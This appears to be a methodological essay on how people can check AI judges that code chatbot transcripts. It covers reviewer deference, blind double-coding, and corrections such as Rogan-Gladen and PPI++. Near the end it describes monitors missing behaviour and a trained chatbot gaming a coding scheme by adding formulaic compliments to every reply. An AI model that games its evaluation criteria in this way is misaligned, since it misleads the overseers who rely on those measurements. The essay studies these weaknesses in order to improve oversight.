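No published experiment seems to have compared reviewers given manual codes and quotations with reviewers given a free-form verdict, so the argument that codes improve oversight lacks direct experimental support. Experiments on other kinds of help for reviewers have had mixed results.

The closest study is *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), in which people recruited online checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. They had help from an AI assistant, and each group saw a different amount of its output. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked model answers, some of which highlighted the facts the model had used. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave people logic questions from a law school admission test along with an AI's answer,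 which was wrong 40% of the time.

| Help that people received | Comparison group | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results and quoted evidence (Jain and colleagues) | No help | 79.3%, against 71.3% | 64.0%, against 61.5% |
| Highlighted facts (*HoT*) | Answers without highlights | 84.5%, against 78.8% | 54.8%, against 72.2% |
| AI-written explanation (Cohen and colleagues) | The AI's answer alone | 89.2%, against 62.5% | 47.5%, against 27.5% |

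The highlights made students about 25% faster but also more likely to accept a wrong answer. The explanations of logic questions helped people in both situations, though people still missed more than half of the AI's errors. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, on visual puzzles, explanations raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. This may be because readers can check a verbal argument step by step, but find it harder to compare a description of a visual pattern with the picture.

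The figures from Jain and colleagues cover the sentences on which the assistant was least confident. Quoted evidence helped people when the assistant's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. People who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict were correct up to 86% of the time when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. In a later round, when participants had more practice, the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the evidence, reasoning and verdict together lowered their accuracy.

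A coded record contains a quotation and the model's code, so a reviewer who sees them together may defer to the model. It would probably be safer to show the passage and the definition first and reveal the model's code only after the reviewer has chosen a code.

Reviewers also deferred to a model in a study that used codebooks. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowd workers code excerpts from community conversations. In the main experiment, five people read each of 200 excerpts about health and vaccination and chose from 20 labels. The majority's labels overlapped with 40% of GPT-4's when people worked unaided, and with 81% to 87% when they saw GPT-4's suggestions. The suggestions made them more confident but no faster. With the suggestions, the number of excerpts labeled "Basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19.

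Some of the suggestions may have reminded people of labels they had overlooked, so the shift may not all have been error. But testing GPT-4 against the assisted labels would have given an F1 score of 0.79, compared with 0.47 against the unaided labels. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' agreement with a model also rose, from 43.9% to 71.5%, once they saw its suggestions.

Detailed evidence can make a judgment more persuasive without making it more accurate. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) cites a user study in which people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them. In *DramaGrow* (2026), which tests AI models as judges of serial drama, reviewers most often accepted the reasons from the judge that wrote the longest outputs and cited the most evidence. The study measured acceptance separately from accuracy, so their acceptance doesn't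 show that the judge was right more often.

### A working procedure

A developer who wants the benefits of coding without much deference could work as follows:

1. One or more models code everything. For each code they record the passage and the rule, and the developer stores the transcripts with the versions of the model and codebook.
2. The developer draws a random sample of transcripts. Two trained people code it independently, without seeing the models' codes, and then settle their differences.
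3. People also code the contested cases. These include transcripts on which the models disagree, codes that change when the codebook's entries change order, and remarks marked "uncodable".
4. The developer uses the random sample to estimate error rates and correct the totals, and uses the contested cases to correct individual codes and improve the codebook.
5. After any change to the codebook or the model, people code a fresh random sample.

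Parikh divided the work in a similar way in *Conduct Under Pressure*, with models coding every transcript and a person ruling on disagreements.

Double-coding the sample also shows on which codes people agree too poorly for the sample to reveal much about the model's errors.

Many published checks skip the blinding in step 2. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) reports 96% agreement in a check of a random 20% of its judges' results, 272 in all. But the checkers compared each item with the recorded verdict, which may have raised the figure. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports that its labelling form showed the judge's verdict and made people more likely to agree with it. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) proposes hiding the judges' scores from experts, but that stage has not yet been carried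 out.

Sometimes a person needs the model's help to find the relevant passage in a long document. For *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026), a researcher used the model's reasons to locate passages, but then judged each passage only against the code's definition. The paper notes that the model's reasons may still have anchored the researcher's judgments.

### Errors that nobody disputes

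Sending contested cases to people is a good use of their time. Jain and colleagues ran their AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. Giving those sentences to people raised accuracy across all 1,918 sentences from 87.7% to 89.3%, or to 91.3% if the people also saw quoted evidence.

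But these figures also imply that the AI made about 236 errors, of which only about 111 were in the 280 sentences that people received. The other 125 or so were in the remaining sentences. The AI was right on about 92% of those, but there were many more of them.

Comparing different models doesn't solve this problem, because models often make the same mistakes. On all seven of Rao and Callison-Burch's datasets that mainly used rating scales, the model judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. For one set of assistant replies, the average weighted kappa was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and labels. The gap is smaller in *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models go along with research misconduct. The kappa between its two judges was 0.94, and their kappas with the majority judgment of three people were 0.86 and 0.87.

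A random sample of transcripts can uncover these shared errors because any transcript can be selected, including those on which all the models agree. A sample of contested cases can't show how common errors are overall, as *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) says of its own targeted audit. Checking a random sample of only the passages the model flagged would reveal false alarms but none of the cases the model missed.

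A simple random sample may contain too few examples of a rare code or an unusual kind of conversation, so the developer can divide the material into groups and sample from each one. *SciIntBench* sampled 200 responses for each of five ways a user might frame a request, and found that agreement was lowest when the user disguised the misconduct.

### Correcting a total

Suppose a judge flags sycophancy in 12% of transcripts. The human-coded sample shows that it catches 80% of the sycophantic transcripts (a sensitivity of 0.80) and correctly leaves 95% of the others unflagged (a specificity of 0.95). The flagged share is then made up of hits and false alarms:

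flagged share = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected rate here is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or about 9.3%. In 1,000 transcripts, about 93 would be sycophantic, and the judge would flag 75 of them. It would also flag 45 of the other 907, for a total of 120. The correction gives a better total, but it doesn't identify which transcripts are the 45 false alarms or the roughly 18 missed cases.

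*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge's errors make the raw figure too high when the true rate is low and too low when the true rate is high. With the error rates in this example, the switch happens at a true rate of 20%. A company that reduced sycophancy from 40% to 5% would therefore see the raw figure fall only from 35% to about 9%.

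The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. If the judge had flagged only 3% of transcripts, the formula would give an impossible true rate of −2.7%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* reports a real example from one film catalogue, where specificity was estimated from only three human labels and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

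*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that coding more transcripts by machine does little to make the corrected rate more precise, because the uncertainty about the judge's error rates remains. Suppose people code a random sample of 300 transcripts and find about 28 sycophantic, and the judge codes 10,000. The 95% interval for the corrected rate then runs from roughly 6% to 13%, and it would be almost as wide if the judge coded a million.

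Error rates measured on one kind of material may not apply to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to find similar comments in peer reviews, and corrected its counts using a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. None of the human-checked pairs consisted of two comments written by people, so the paper had to assume that the model was equally accurate on such pairs. It calls this assumption plausible but untested.

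*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly assuming that a judge has the same error rates for different models can distort a comparison. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology exam questions, and a third model judged the answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw judgments put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' results with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded the true difference. The judge was much worse at recognising Gemma's errors than Qwen's. Anyone who uses a judge to compare two chatbots, or two versions of one, therefore needs a human-coded sample from each.

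### Combining many machine codes with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human codes and uses the machine codes to adjust for an unrepresentative sample. Fiedler gives the formula for a refined version, PPI++:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in the sample)

Suppose people find sycophancy in 10% of the 300 sampled transcripts. The judge flags 13% of the same transcripts but only 12% of the whole set, so the sample probably contains slightly too many sycophantic ones. The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's codes follow the human ones, and is about 0.6 here. The estimate is 10% + 0.6 × (12% − 13%), or 9.4%. If the judge's codes were unrelated to the human ones, λ would be close to 0 and the estimate would be close to the human rate of 10%.

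With a true rate of 9.3%, 300 human codes and 10,000 machine codes, the approximate margins of error would be:

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human codes alone | ±3.3 points |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | ±3.7 points |
| PPI++ | ±2.5 points |

Rogan and Gladen's correction does slightly worse here than ignoring the judge. It uses the human sample only to estimate the judge's error rates and doesn't use the number of sycophantic transcripts in that sample. PPI++ uses both kinds of information.

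However, PPI++ needs a human-coded sample that represents the material. Rogan and Gladen's correction can also work when sycophancy is more or less common in the sample than in the full set, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Lee and colleagues prefer the correction for that reason. With it, a developer can seek out extra examples of a rare code, which a random sample might hardly contain.

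Design-based supervised learning, a method from the social sciences, can combine the random sample with the contested cases. The researcher sets in advance the chance that a person will code each transcript. When a person finds an error in the machine's code, the researcher divides the correction by that chance, so that it also accounts for similar transcripts nobody checked. Researchers can use the corrected codes in later analyses, such as testing whether newer chatbots are less sycophantic.

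Suppose the models disagree about 80 of 1,000 transcripts. People code all 80, plus a random quarter of the other 920. If they find three sycophantic transcripts in that quarter that every model missed, each counts as four, which implies about 12 missed cases among the 920. This method works only if the researcher knows each transcript's chance of selection and none of those chances is zero. If people reviewed only the 80 contested transcripts, the other 920 would have no chance of selection.

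All these methods treat the settled human codes as correct, but those codes can be wrong too. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had three trained people and five models apply 72 codes to 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI system. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between people's codes and models' codes averaged 0.30, compared with 0.52 between people. Someone who looked only at agreement would have concluded that the models coded worse.

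Another expert then compared pairs of code sets without knowing who had produced them. When one set came from a person and the other from a model, the expert preferred the person's 51.5% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. For several codes, the expert rejected a reading that the human coders shared and chose the models' instead. This was one expert's opinion, so it doesn't show which codes were right, but it is a reason to have someone compare a few human and machine codes blind before correcting thousands of machine codes to match the human ones.

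### What a reviewer can still miss

A model's stated reason for a code may not be what led to it. When He and colleagues reversed the order of the entries in their codebook, about one code in five changed, although the rules were the same. A reviewer reading a sensible reason for one of those codes could not tell that the code depended on the order.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses a second model to check whether each explanation supports its verdict. This could catch contradictions like the one Han and Kim found, but not cases where the model chose a code because its label was familiar and gave a different, plausible reason. Reviewers should therefore treat the reason as an argument to test against the passage, not as an account of how the model reached the code. To investigate why the model chose a code, a developer has to change something and run the judge again,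 for example without the quoted passage.

Coders can also miss behaviour that the scheme doesn't list. If a chatbot counsellor made up a statistic about relapse, a MITI coder would probably record it as Giving Information, because that code doesn't depend on accuracy. An "uncodable" option wouldn't help, since the remark fits a code. A reviewer who checked every code against its definition would find nothing wrong.

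This blind spot may grow if developers train a system to score well on a scheme, because the system may learn to satisfy the wording without learning the behaviour the scheme was meant to capture. A chatbot rewarded for affirmations could add a specific compliment to every reply, and each one might meet the definition. The codes would be accurate, but a high count would no longer indicate good counselling. Keeping some criteria out of training and checking whether users benefit would both help to reveal this.

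Open-ended reading partly solves both problems. Before looking at the codes, a person or a model reads some randomly chosen transcripts and describes anything important or odd. If several descriptions mention invented statistics, the developer can add a code for them to the scheme and apply it to all the stored transcripts. People can then measure how well the judge applies the new code.

Such a reading is itself a free-form judgment, with the weaknesses that led people to use manuals. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had a model judge score one-sentence interpretations, written by five models, of interviews with mathematics teachers. The judge's scores followed the broad trends in human ratings of the five models but often differed from human ratings of individual excerpts, especially where the meaning was subtle or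 not literal. The researchers recommend using such judges for screening, not for replacing people. A model reader may also overlook the same things as the model coder, so people need to do at least some of the open-ended reading themselves. And if developers start to train systems on the open-ended reader's approval, the systems may learn to tailor their responses to that reader too.
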